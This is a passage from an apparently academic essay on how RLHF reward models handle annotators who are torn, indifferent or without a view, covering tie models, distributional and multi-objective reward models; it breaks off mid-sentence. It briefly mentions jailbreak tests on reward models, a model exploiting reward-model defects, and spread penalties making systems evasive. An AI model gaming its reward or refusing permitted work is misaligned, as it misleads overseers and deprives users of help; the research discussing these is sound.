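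Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that the relevant credences are those a person's evidence supports, which may differ from the ones he has. Bob's 10% would then count only if the speeches gave him good reason for it. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, argues that moral and factual uncertainty only appear to differ, and draws on a well-known type of case, the standard version of which is in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with any of three drugs. The first would relieve it. Of the other two, one would cure it completely and one would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the first drug, although she knows it isn't the best one.

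On Weatherson and Harman's view, the torn annotator should choose A if telling really is the better advice, whatever his moral credences are. He can't check this independently of his own judgment, so their view gives him little practical help. For a developer, it means an annotator who chooses B because of the higher stakes hasn't given a more responsible label than one who chooses A. The annotator's doubts about the facts, such as whether the news would comfort the relative, would still matter.

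Weatherson's argument applies less directly to annotation than Harman's. It concerns choices in which one option is certainly permissible, like ordering tofu, and it sets public policy aside. In the deathbed case, neither telling nor staying silent is certainly permissible. A label that affects advice to many users is also more like a public policy than a personal choice.

Even if hedging is right, annotators may not be the ones who should do it. The rules are about what to do, but a developer often wants to know what annotators think. If annotators adjust their answers for the stakes and the developer adjusts for them again, the developer will count the stakes twice. Asking "Which advice do you think is more likely to be right?" would keep the annotator's belief separate from any hedging.

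### Answers that seem equal or incomparable

An annotator who is certain that the two answers are equally good may choose either under all three rules. Few people are that certain. Suppose an annotator has a credence of 0.6 that the answers are equally good and 0.4 that A is better. MacAskill and colleagues hold that he should choose A, because it is at least as good as B on every view he takes seriously and better on one. Many such annotators would produce a large majority for A, even though each thinks the answers are probably equally good.

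For incomparability, the book suggests trying every way of filling in the missing comparison and accepting only the conclusions that hold in all of them. Suppose an annotator has a credence of 0.4 that A is better by 10 points and 0.6 that the answers are incomparable, and that the missing comparison could be filled in with anything from a 5-point lead for A to a 5-point lead for B. A's expected lead is then between 1 and 7 points, so she should choose A. If the range is 10 points in each direction, the expected result runs from a 10-point lead for A to a 2-point lead for B. In that case neither answer is the right choice, but they aren't equally good choices either, so forcing her to pick a label would record a judgment she can't justify.

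### No credences to start from

The annotator who has never considered the question may have no credences for these rules to use, or for assigning delegates in a moral parliament. One could instead ask what her evidence supports, as Sepielli does, but she would first have to think about that evidence, and in doing so she would be forming a view.

A tempting shortcut is to assign equal credences, so that A and B get 0.5 each. The trouble is that the result depends on how one lists the possibilities:

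| Possibilities listed | Credence that A is better |
|---|---|
| A is better; B is better | 1/2 |
| A is better; B is better; they are equal | 1/3 |
| A is better; B is better; they are equal; they are incomparable | 1/4 |
| A is better because people have a right to the truth; A is better because secrets harm families; B is better | 2/3 |

The number of buttons in the interface is not evidence about morality, so having two buttons doesn't justify the two-way list. Equal credences do make sense for the position of the answers. If software places the answers at random and one of them is better, anyone who hasn't read them should have a credence of 0.5 that the better one is on the left.

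Equal credences also make ignorance look like balanced evidence. *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) distinguishes risk, in which a person can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, in which she can't yet do so. Getting from uncertainty to risk is an achievement, and a principle that assigns equal probabilities makes it trivial. The annotator with no view hasn't earned a credence of 0.5, though the hospice chaplain who has thought about deathbed honesty for twenty years may have.

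One alternative is to record a second number for the *weight of evidence*, meaning how much evidence lies behind a credence. As a simplification, suppose that a person's credence in A is the share of her considerations that favor it. The chaplain has 20 on each side and a newcomer has one on each side, so both have a credence of 0.5. Three new considerations in favor of A would raise the chaplain's credence to 23/43, or 0.53, and the newcomer's to 4/5, or 0.8. For someone with no considerations, the share is 0/0, which is undefined. This seems to describe having no view better than 0.5 does.

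Another alternative is an *imprecise credence*, which is a range instead of a single number. With the stakes from the worked example, A's expected lead is 40p − 30 points, where p is the credence in the honesty view. If the torn annotator's credence runs from 0.55 to 0.65, the lead is between −8 and −4, so B is favored across the whole range. If the annotator with no view has a range from 0 to 1, the lead could be anything from −30 to 10, and the calculation favors neither answer. A known drawback is that evidence can fail to narrow a range this wide. If the range includes starting credences arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, some of them will stay near those extremes after any ordinary amount of evidence.

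Both alternatives distinguish the torn annotator from the one with no view, but neither gives the torn annotator a reason to choose A or B. Her forced label therefore can't express her moral judgment, though there might be some other reason to count it.

### What annotators are there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can give evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can have authority, which means their decision gives the designers a reason to act on it even if the designers disagree. Coyne doesn't discuss annotators who have no view, but a missing view has different consequences in each role.

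**Extending the designers' judgment.** Coyne places InstructGPT here because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. An annotator in this role needs to know what the designers would choose, and her own moral opinion doesn't matter. If the guidelines clearly favor honesty, she can give a good label even if she has never thought about deathbeds. If she doesn't know what the designers want, her guess is an error. The designers can correct it without wronging her and learn from it where the guidelines need more detail.

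**Giving evidence about a fact.** If one answer really gives better moral advice, guesses make it harder to identify. Suppose 101 annotators judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right in about 98% of cases. Adding 100 people who guess at random lowers that to about 92%. A developer who can identify the guesses should leave them out.

**Giving evidence about a community.** When the aim is to learn what people think, the number who have no view is part of the answer. Suppose 42 of 100 people favor telling, 18 favor silence and 40 have no view. Dropping those 40 gives 70% support for telling, and making them flip a coin gives about 62%. Neither figure shows that fewer than half of the people favor telling. The developer should report all three numbers.

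**Having authority.** Coyne compares annotators in this role to a "mini-legislature" whose standing comes from being a random and representative group. Nobody inspects legislators' reasons before counting their votes, so designers who removed votes they considered uninformed would take back the power they had given annotators. But legislators can abstain, which a forced choice prevents annotators from doing, and if many of them guess, chance may decide a close vote. An annotator in this role should be free to abstain, or to hear the arguments and then vote, as she chooses.

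The right role for annotators on the question about the dying relative is disputed. Coyne recommends the evidence role when a standard exists independently of the annotators, and the extension or authority role when reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the question. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have such a standard. Designers still have to choose, because some combinations of roles are inconsistent. For example, they can't select annotators for agreeing with them and also claim that those annotators represent the public.

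Annotators also need to know which standard to apply. Coyne points out that an instruction to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves unclear whether annotators should apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment. A "no view" button has the same problem, since one annotator may press it because she has no moral opinion and another because he has a firm opinion but doesn't know what the company wants.

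### Does leaving labels out silence people?

The strongest objection to excluding these labels is that people with no view are not a random sample. In the surveys described earlier, less educated and less politically informed people chose "no opinion" more often. Suppose there are two groups of 50 annotators, and 10% of the first group and 40% of the second have no view. Excluding those people leaves 45 in the first group and 30 in the second, so the first group's share of the votes rises from 50% to 60%. Coyne notes that excluding a group from judgments about harm can be an injustice in itself and can lose knowledge that only its members have.

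Counting guesses wouldn't restore the second group's influence. If its other 30 members all favored silence, 20 coin flips would add about ten votes each for silence and telling, and reduce the group's support for silence from 100% to 80%. Giving more weight to the 30 would restore the group's share of the vote, but this assumes that the missing 20 would have agreed with them. It would be better to find out why so many had no view. They may have lacked time or background, or found the question foreign to how their families handle death. Some may have hidden an opinion they expected the company to dislike.

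It also matters who decides that an annotator has no view. If she says so herself, leaving her out of the count for A and B respects what she said. If a developer infers it from inconsistent answers and filters on that basis, the filter may remove people who are torn, and Ghafouri and colleagues' simulations suggest that it can change which requests count as harmful. An annotator's own report is therefore a much better reason to exclude her than a statistical filter. Even then, the developer should keep the record and publish how many people in each group had no view.

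### The annotator's doubts and the designer's

Designers can be very uncertain about which annotators are right even when no annotator has any doubts. If 60 people are certain that telling is better and 40 are certain that silence is, a designer who turns the vote into a credence of 0.6 assumes that each person is equally likely to be right, which is a substantial moral claim. Szabo and colleagues similarly define a theory's credence as the extent to which a society advocates it. This may be a fair way to share influence among people who disagree, but it doesn't measure how likely the theory is to be true.

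Annotators who are torn but all lean the same way can vote unanimously, so it would be a mistake for the designer to treat unanimous labels as certainty. How confident the designer should be depends on whether the annotators relied on separate evidence. Suppose ten annotators each report a credence of 0.6 that A is better, each based on separate evidence, and the designer started at 0.5. Each report multiplies the odds in favor of A by 1.5, so all ten raise the designer's credence to about 98%. But if all ten weighed the same arguments about honesty and kindness, the reports after the first add almost nothing, and the designer should stay near 0.6. The second case is probably more realistic, because moral arguments circulate widely.

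The designer's uncertainty also matters differently in each of Coyne's roles. When annotators give evidence, their reports should change the designer's credence. When they have authority, their choice binds the designer even if the designer remains convinced it is wrong. When they extend the designer's judgment, they may be unsure what the designer wants because the designer is undecided, and then more labels won't help until the designer decides.

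## What one-number, tie-allowing and distributional reward models do with each state

The standard Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer one score. Some alternatives also predict how often annotators will call two answers tied, and others give each answer a range of scores. Both alternatives can work well when an annotator judges two answers to be equal, but neither has a separate way to represent an annotator who is torn or one who has no view.

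### One score per answer

A Bradley-Terry model needs only forced choices, and it gives two answers nearly the same reward whether annotators are evenly torn, have no view or judge the answers equal. Those rewards are accurate for annotators who judge the answers equal, but they leave out the torn annotators' reasons and misrepresent annotators with no view as thinking the answers are equal.

Guesses also shrink the fitted reward gap on comparisons where other annotators have a view. Suppose half the annotators choose A, the answer that urges telling the dying relative, with probability 0.9, and the other half guess at random. A then wins 70% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5), so the fitted gap is ln(70/30), or 0.85. With only the first half's labels, it would be ln(90/10), or 2.20.

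| Share who guess | A's share of labels | Fitted gap | Gap if everyone with a view chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | no limit |
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 | 2.94 |
| 25% | 80% | 1.39 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The last column is an upper limit on the gap between A and B. When half the annotators guess, B gets at least a quarter of the labels however good A is, so the gap can't exceed ln 3.

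The share of guessers varies from question to question, so this dilution shrinks some gaps more than others. If it shrank them all by the same factor, it would do little harm, because the developer could reduce the penalty weight β to match. Suppose B is the clearer answer, and clarity is worth 1.5 points to everyone. If the reward model learns about clarity and deathbed honesty from separate comparisons and adds the results, A should win by 2.20 − 1.5, or 0.7 points. With the diluted moral gap of 0.85, B wins by 0.65. The reward model would favor silence because many annotators had never thought about the moral question.

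Dilution also makes the remaining preference harder to detect. When half the annotators guess, A's lead over an even split falls from 40 percentage points to 20, and it takes about four times as many labels to distinguish that lead from chance. Pukdee and colleagues find more generally that a model needs less data to learn scores when the gaps between them are large.

Annotators who follow a shortcut can reverse or widen the gap instead of just shrinking it. Suppose those without a view always pick the longer answer. If B is longer, A wins only 45% of the time and the gap becomes −0.20. If A is longer, it wins 95% of the time and the gap grows to 2.94.

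Real reward models often don't produce the small score gaps that the theory predicts for evenly split labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compared each pair of answers and could declare a tie. A model trained on majority votes gave its higher-scoring answer an average 66% chance of winning when most annotators had called the pair tied, and 79% when nobody opposed the majority's choice. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 58% and 67%. Any model whose scores vary will average above 50% here, because the chance is always that of the answer it scores higher. When annotators took opposite sides, the gaps were about as large as when they agreed.

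The even-split argument assumes many labels per pair. A network trained on majority votes gets only one winner per pair and learns to predict it, so a large gap doesn't rule out indecision among annotators.

A developer can keep the single score but add information about how strong each preference was. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried three measures of strength on MultiPref. Using agreement among annotators improved accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Annotators' own reports of strength added 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times didn't help. Agreement seems to be the most useful of the three, but it falls whether annotators are torn, guessing or in firm disagreement.

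### Adding ties to the formula

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties long before anyone trained a chatbot. Let a and b stand for e raised to the scores of answers A and B. The model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 is

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / ((a + νb)(b + νa))

and Davidson's, from 1970, is

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

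Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's model each have a parameter ν that controls how common ties are. Setting ν to 1 in the first, or to 0 in the second, removes ties and restores the Bradley-Terry formula.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the origins of the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. Rao and Kupper assumed that judges cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold, ln ν, and so declare a tie. Davidson kept the odds of A winning rather than B at a to b, as in the original formula, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning.

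Suppose 30% of annotators choose A, 40% declare a tie and 30% choose B. A and B win equally often, so a = b and the score gap is zero in both models. Rao and Kupper's first formula becomes 1/(1 + ν) = 0.3, which gives ν = 2.33 and a threshold of 0.85. Davidson's becomes 1/(2 + 2ν) = 0.3, which gives ν = 0.67. With these values, both models' tie formulas give 40%.

The choice of model matters more when the vote is lopsided. If 50% choose A, 40% declare a tie and 10% choose B, the gap depends on what the developer does with the ties:

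| Treatment of ties | Score gap |
|---|---|
| Count each as half a win for both answers, then fit Bradley-Terry | 0.85 |
| Fit Rao and Kupper's model | 1.10 |
| Fit Davidson's model | 1.61 |
| Drop them, then fit Bradley-Terry | 1.61 |

According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), earlier work on ranking chatbots counted ties as half-wins. Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping the ties only because the example has one pair with its own ν. When many pairs share one ν, an unusually high number of ties on one pair pulls that pair's scores closer together. Rao and Kupper's gap of 1.10 would imply odds of 3 to 1 in the Bradley-Terry model, but in this example A leads B by 5 to 1 among people who chose. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that those odds don't follow the usual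 formula in Rao and Kupper's model.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, consider people whose judgments follow Rao and Kupper's model but who must settle ties by a coin flip because the interface doesn't allow them. A Bradley-Terry fit to these judgments underestimates every reward gap. With ν = 5, for example, it estimates a true gap of 2 as about 1.3. The underestimate is never more than ln((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.96 in this case, because people in the model seldom tie when one answer is much better. People who have no view may guess even when one answer is much better, so the underestimate they cause has no such limit.

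### What a tie stands for

In both models, ties are most likely when the scores are equal and become less likely as the gap between them grows. A tie therefore counts as evidence that the two answers are close in value, which fits an annotator who judges them equal.

It doesn't suit torn annotators, who may click "tie" because no other button comes closer to their view. If annotators split 30–40–30 both on two polite greetings and on the two answers about the dying relative, the models fit the same numbers to both pairs, and the result doesn't show that one choice could hurt somebody. The models' predictions are also doubtful. If the developer improves A by 1 point, Davidson's model, with ν = 0.67, predicts that A's share will rise from 30% to 46% and B's will fall from 30% to 17%. People who considered the originals equal might well respond like this, but if most people were torn, the votes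 might hardly move.

A tie option reduces the dilution that guessers cause, as long as they use it. In the earlier group, half choose A with probability 0.9. If the other half, who have no view, click "tie" instead of guessing, the responses are 45% for A, 50% ties and 5% for B. Davidson's model, fitted to this pair alone, recovers the full gap of 2.20. But *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that different values of ν suit different settings, and a moral question that few people have considered may differ greatly from the rest of a dataset. If equally good answers elsewhere tie only 20% of the time, the shared ν is 0.25 and the best-fitting gap for this pair is 1.07. The model then treats ties from annotators who have no view as evidence that telling and staying silent are nearly equally good.

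Data from chatbot users also give reason for caution about what ties mean. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed three sets of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Between 30% and 40% ended in draws. Draws were almost as common between chatbots with very different ratings as between closely matched ones. They were 37% more likely on the questions a language model rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. Rating systems that ignored draws predicted later outcomes 0.5% to 3% better in relative terms, even though those outcomes included draws.

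This finding suggests that ties depend partly on the question asked, which a single ν can't represent. It doesn't refute the tie models, because a chatbot's rating summarizes its answers to all questions, while the models concern two particular answers. A strong chatbot and a weak one can give equally good answers to an easy question. The most subjective questions produced fewer draws than average, so a tie button might record less indecision on moral questions than one would hope.

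### Training language models on ties

Developers have usually discarded ties. Chen and colleagues note that the teams behind two open language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, trained on pairs with a clear winner, much as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. To find out what is lost by discarding ties, Chen and colleagues used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is how much more likely it becomes during training.

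In one experiment, a language model translated many Chinese sentences into English, 32 times each, and an automatic measure scored the quality of the translations. The best and worst translations of a sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the translations worse. Adding them as ties, with either Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's formula, avoided most of this decline in quality and kept the model closer to its starting point.

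The researchers then used the scores to classify new pairs as clear or tied. With Rao and Kupper's rule and the lightest penalty they tried, the results were:

| Training | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs, ordinary DPO | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Clear and tied pairs, ordinary DPO | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Clear and tied pairs, Rao-Kupper DPO | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

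The model trained without ties usually gave one of two tied translations an almost 100% chance of winning. Dropping undecided comparisons can therefore leave a model strongly favoring one option in pairs where people would see no difference. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes the same problem in reward models for generated video.

Anthropic's feedback data has no ties, so Liu and colleagues asked two language models whether the answers in each pair were equally good. A Llama model labeled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and a Qwen model labeled 3,553. A language model trained with these ties did better against one trained by ordinary DPO as the share of tied pairs in its training data rose, and it clearly won when all the pairs were ties.

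In another experiment, they corrected for the random choices that the original annotators would have made when they had no preference. This raised a small model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 53.3% to 60.4%. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests that the test used only about 240 comparisons, so the gain could be due to chance. A larger model with the same correction won 56% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO according to one AI judge, and 54% according to the other.

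Both studies support keeping ties, but their ties were pairs of answers that an automatic quality measure or a language model judged equal in quality. Neither study examined what happens when people click "tie" because they are torn or have no view.

Developers can also construct ties. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, take an answer that people preferred and change only a feature that shouldn't matter, such as its length. They then train the reward model to treat the two versions as equally likely to win, which pushes the score gap between them toward zero. The push is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the current gap. It is zero if the model scores the versions equally, and about twice as strong for a gap of 3 as for a gap of 1. Choosing the most useful ties reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random selection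 did. *SoliReward* (2025) uses ties between pairs of good videos to keep a model from exploiting defects in the reward model to earn high scores.

This could counteract annotators who have no view and always pick the longer answer. It would not restore the gap that random guesses shrink, since random guesses don't favor any feature.

### A range of scores for each answer

*Distributional* reward models give each answer a probability distribution over scores. The approach became known through Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their mean-and-variance model still takes forced choices, but fits an average μ and a spread σ to each answer, and predicts

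P(A chosen) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. As with yes-or-no survey answers, the vote on one pair can't separate a large spread from a small difference in averages, so the model has to learn the spread from how an answer fares against many others. An answer with a small spread beats nearly everything below it and loses to nearly everything above it, while an answer with a large spread has less predictable results.

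Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced the model to deal with *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. In their main experiment, they mixed Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels without marking which was which, so the hidden context was the instruction each labeler had followed. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The mean-and-variance model did so for 30.5% when the researchers compared the averages of the score distributions, but for 20.3% when they compared the 1st percentiles. The same switch lowered the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% for a version that spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons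 stayed between 66% and 68%.

The bottom 1% point works here because harmful answers to jailbreaks do well on one set of instructions and badly on the other, which gives them a large spread. But a large spread can have other causes. Suppose everyone agrees that three alternatives are worth −1, 0 and 1, and annotators compare answer A with each of them:

| What annotators do with A | A beats −1 | A beats 0 | A beats 1 |
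|---|---|---|---|
| All value it at 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always value it at 2, half always at −2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Each values it at 2 half the time and at −2 otherwise | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, people judge A and the middle alternative equal, and the model fits a spread close to zero. The spread therefore distinguishes this row from the others, which the single vote between those two alternatives cannot do because it is 50–50 in every row. The other three rows (disagreement between people, conflict within each person and the absence of a view) produce identical data, so the model has to fit the same very large spread to all of them.

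Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately merge these cases by defining hidden context to include differences between annotators, mixed instructions, facts that only the annotator can see, and noisy decisions. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) criticizes distributional models because averaging over the hidden context discards information about who gave each label. Even if the same people consistently favored honesty across hundreds of questions, each answer's distribution would show only that opinions varied.

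### Detecting disagreement with a fitted spread

Zhang and colleagues adapted the mean-and-variance model to detect disagreement. They trained it on all annotators' labels, including ties, and distinguished slight from strong preferences. In their model, annotators call a tie when two answers' scores differ by less than 0.5.

They tested it on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators rated each answer. Annotators took opposite sides on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting cases where every preference was slight. They scored each reward model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

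| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five ratings | not tested | 0.648 |

The distributional models do better than a single score, but 0.65 is a weak basis for decisions about individual pairs. It is also unclear what kind of disagreement they detect. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of it reflects annotators' differing tastes, not mistakes, because they could usually find a reasonable source of disagreement in a sample of divided pairs. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. This shows what people could reasonably disagree about, but without repeated labels it can't show whether each annotator would take the same side again.

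The meaning of the spread also depends on whether the interface lets annotators record a tie. In a simplified version of their model with only wins and ties, suppose 30 of 100 annotators choose A, 30 choose B and 40 have no view. If those 40 click "tie", the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.95. If there is no tie option and the 40 guess, splitting evenly, the dataset has 50 votes for each side and no ties. The fitted spread then grows as large as training allows, which makes the same annotators look completely polarized instead of mildly divided.

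*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to assign a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, so that the chosen answer's rating is likely to be higher than the rejected one's. The paper presents a wide distribution as a sign that the model is unsure, and one with several peaks as a sign that annotators disagree. The 32-billion-parameter version of the model averaged 74.2 on four tests of reward models, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o.

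The benchmark results don't test that interpretation, because they measure only how well the model picks the better answer. There is also reason to doubt it, because guessing can produce the same two peaks as an even split between annotators who love an answer and annotators who hate it. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 10, and annotators guess whenever they compare an answer with alternatives that everyone rates between 2 and 9. The answer wins half the time against each alternative, so the only distribution that fits puts half its probability on 1 and half on 10.

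### Uncertainty from scarce data

A reward model can also be uncertain because it was trained on too few labels. If 6 out of 10 annotators choose A, the fitted gap is 0.41 with a margin of error of about 1.3. If 600 out of 1,000 do, the gap is the same but the margin is about 0.13. More data reduces this kind of uncertainty, but not the spread that comes from people who disagree, waver or guess.

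Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method does not try to measure uncertainty from limited data, and that its distributions need not narrow even with infinite data. The ordinal model fits its distributions to choices in much the same way, so the ordinal model's wide distributions can't be taken as a measure of that uncertainty either.

A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how far their scores differ. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained ten on Anthropic's dataset. In one pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both replies ask what kind the user wants. The average gap between the replies' scores was 0.003 across the ten models, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the models consistently rated the replies as about equally likely to win. A standard deviation of 2 around the same average would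 have meant that the models disagreed widely, leaving it uncertain which reply people preferred. Because all ten learned from the same dataset, comparing them can't reveal a mistake shared by its labels, such as a habit of choosing longer answers.

### The cost of avoiding a wide spread

Some developers may want a system that avoids answers with a large spread, as in the jailbreak experiment. If each answer is scored by the bottom 1% point of a normal distribution, μ − 2.33σ, each one-point increase in σ lowers the score by 2.33 points. Whether penalizing spread is wise depends on where the spread comes from.

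If the spread comes from disagreement between people, the penalty protects a minority who would find an answer very bad, which is valuable when they object to real harm. But on a question that divides the public, every answer that takes a side has a large spread, so the system will learn to be evasive even with a user who wants a direct opinion.

If the spread comes from conflict within annotators, telling and staying silent may have equally large spreads, and then the penalty doesn't help choose between them. It favors a third answer that provokes no strong reaction, which could be either a thoughtful explanation of what the choice depends on or a suggestion to talk to a counselor. A torn annotator could say which of these would help, but the spread doesn't include the annotator's reasons.

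When annotators guess, a system that ranks answers by their bottom 1% point unintentionally penalizes the answers they guessed about. Suppose a useful answer to an unfamiliar moral question has an average score of 2 and a spread of 1, entirely because many annotators had no view and guessed. A bland answer has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2. Their bottom 1% points are −0.33 and 0.03, so the system gives the bland answer, although no annotator objected to the useful one. Over many questions, the system would choose bland answers most often on the subjects that annotators had thought about least.

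Caution makes more sense when the uncertainty comes from scarce data, because the model may be wrong about an answer unlike any it has seen, and more labels can correct it. A developer who mistakes guesses for scarce data wastes money on extra labels, since labels from people with no view leave the spread as wide as before. A developer who makes the opposite mistake treats a question as permanently contested when another hundred labels would have settled it.

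More labels and repeated questions can separate scarce data and lasting disagreement from the other causes, but they can't separate annotators who are torn from those who are guessing. To treat these two groups differently, a reward model needs other information from annotators and a separate term for conflict.

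## Reward models that represent conflict and missing views separately

A reward model that combines everything annotators care about into one total cannot show when two values conflict. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, by Drago, Mussi and colleagues, uses a *multi-objective Bradley-Terry model*, which keeps a separate score for each objective, such as honesty and kindness. Annotators choose among four labels: better, worse, equal and incomparable. The model can distinguish a conflict between objectives from a judgment that two options are equal. It has no label for annotators who have no view, so a developer would have to add one.

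### Four labels from two scores

Suppose answer A leads answer B by h points on honesty and by k points on kindness, where a negative number means that A is behind. Each label then gets a score of its own:

- *A is better*: (h + k)/2
- *B is better*: −(h + k)/2
- *Equal*: α
- *Incomparable*: γ × |h − k|/√2 + β

The probability of a label is e raised to the label's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four labels. The parameters α and β set how readily the annotator calls answers equal or incomparable, and γ sets how strongly she reacts to conflict. With one objective and no "incomparable" label, the formula reduces to Davidson's model of ties.

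With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model predicts these labels:

| A's lead on honesty and kindness | A better | B better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4 and −4 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1% | 98% |
| 4 and 4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 and 0 | 27% | 0.5% | 10% | 62% |

Two polite greetings might score the same on both honesty and kindness. In the question about the dying relative, the answer that urges telling may be 4 points ahead on honesty and 4 points behind on kindness. A one-number model that added the differences would calculate a gap of zero in both cases, but the four-label model predicts "equal" for the greetings and "incomparable" for the advice.

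Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this model can also reproduce the pattern behind the small-improvement argument. Suppose an improved answer, A+, beats A by 3 points on both objectives, so that annotators call it better than A 84% of the time. If A and B are level on both objectives, annotators will also call A+ better than B 84% of the time. But if A is 4 points ahead of B on honesty and 4 behind on kindness, A+ is 7 ahead and 1 behind, and 93% of the labels comparing A+ with B will still be "incomparable".

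The last row of the table shows a flaw in these settings. A is more honest than B and just as kind, so nothing favors B, yet the most likely label is "incomparable". This happens because the formula measures the difference between A's two leads, even when the objectives don't favor different answers. Flanigan and Si avoid this problem by adding up the evidence for each answer separately. Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives the flaw disappears if γ is below about 0.71. At γ = 0.5, annotators in the last row choose "A is better" 51% of the time and "incomparable" 29% of the time, while strong conflict still produces "incomparable" 78% of the time.

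With four or more objectives, however, no value of γ both removes the flaw and guarantees that strong conflict makes "incomparable" the most likely label. This is a limitation for moral questions, where honesty, kindness, family loyalty and the relative's right to decide may all matter at once.

### What the extra scores cost

In the Bradley-Terry model, the training error for any label is a convex function of the score gap, so its graph has no separate valleys where a fitting procedure could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that a four-label model cannot keep this convexity if it makes "equal" the most likely label for evenly matched answers and "incomparable" the most likely label for strongly conflicting ones.

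In the example, suppose an annotator answers "incomparable". The error, which is the negative logarithm of that label's probability, is only 0.02 if A is 4 points ahead on honesty and 4 behind on kindness, or the reverse. Halfway between these two cases, where the answers are level on both values, the error is 1.74. The error is therefore low in two separate regions and higher between them. Other comparisons may show that only one region is right, but a procedure that starts in the other may never get past the higher error to reach it.

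Drago and colleagues bound the error that remains if the procedure stops at a local minimum that isn't the best fit. Their bound includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" labels and does not shrink with more data. They describe a way to find the best fit for two objectives, but the problem is open for three. Their analysis assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features. Training a large neural network is already non-convex, so the theorem may matter less for language models than it first seems.

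The four labels also don't determine what each score means. With two objectives, a developer can recover the scores, but not which score belongs to which objective or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many mixtures of the objectives fit the labels equally well. Drago and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated expert's 5,000 comparisons of paths through a 25-cell grid. The fitted scores closely resembled the expert's goals when there were two, but when the expert also wanted to avoid obstacles, the scores for the other goals included part of the obstacle penalty. A developer who wants a score that measures honesty should therefore ask annotators about honesty directly.

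The simulated expert followed the four-label formula exactly, so this illustration cannot show whether people's labels do.

### Adding the chance that an annotator has a view

Drago and colleagues set aside cases in which people lack information, and warn against confusing incomparability with abstention. But an annotator who sees only their four labels may have no way to keep the two apart. Suppose answers A and B are equally good on both objectives, but annotators with no view choose "incomparable", and it makes up 60% of the labels. With the settings in the table, the model would fit these labels by placing A about 1.4 points ahead on one objective and 1.4 behind on the other, and so would represent a moral conflict that no annotator felt.

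What the model lacks is a probability, w, that the annotator has a view at all. For a forced choice, the formula would be

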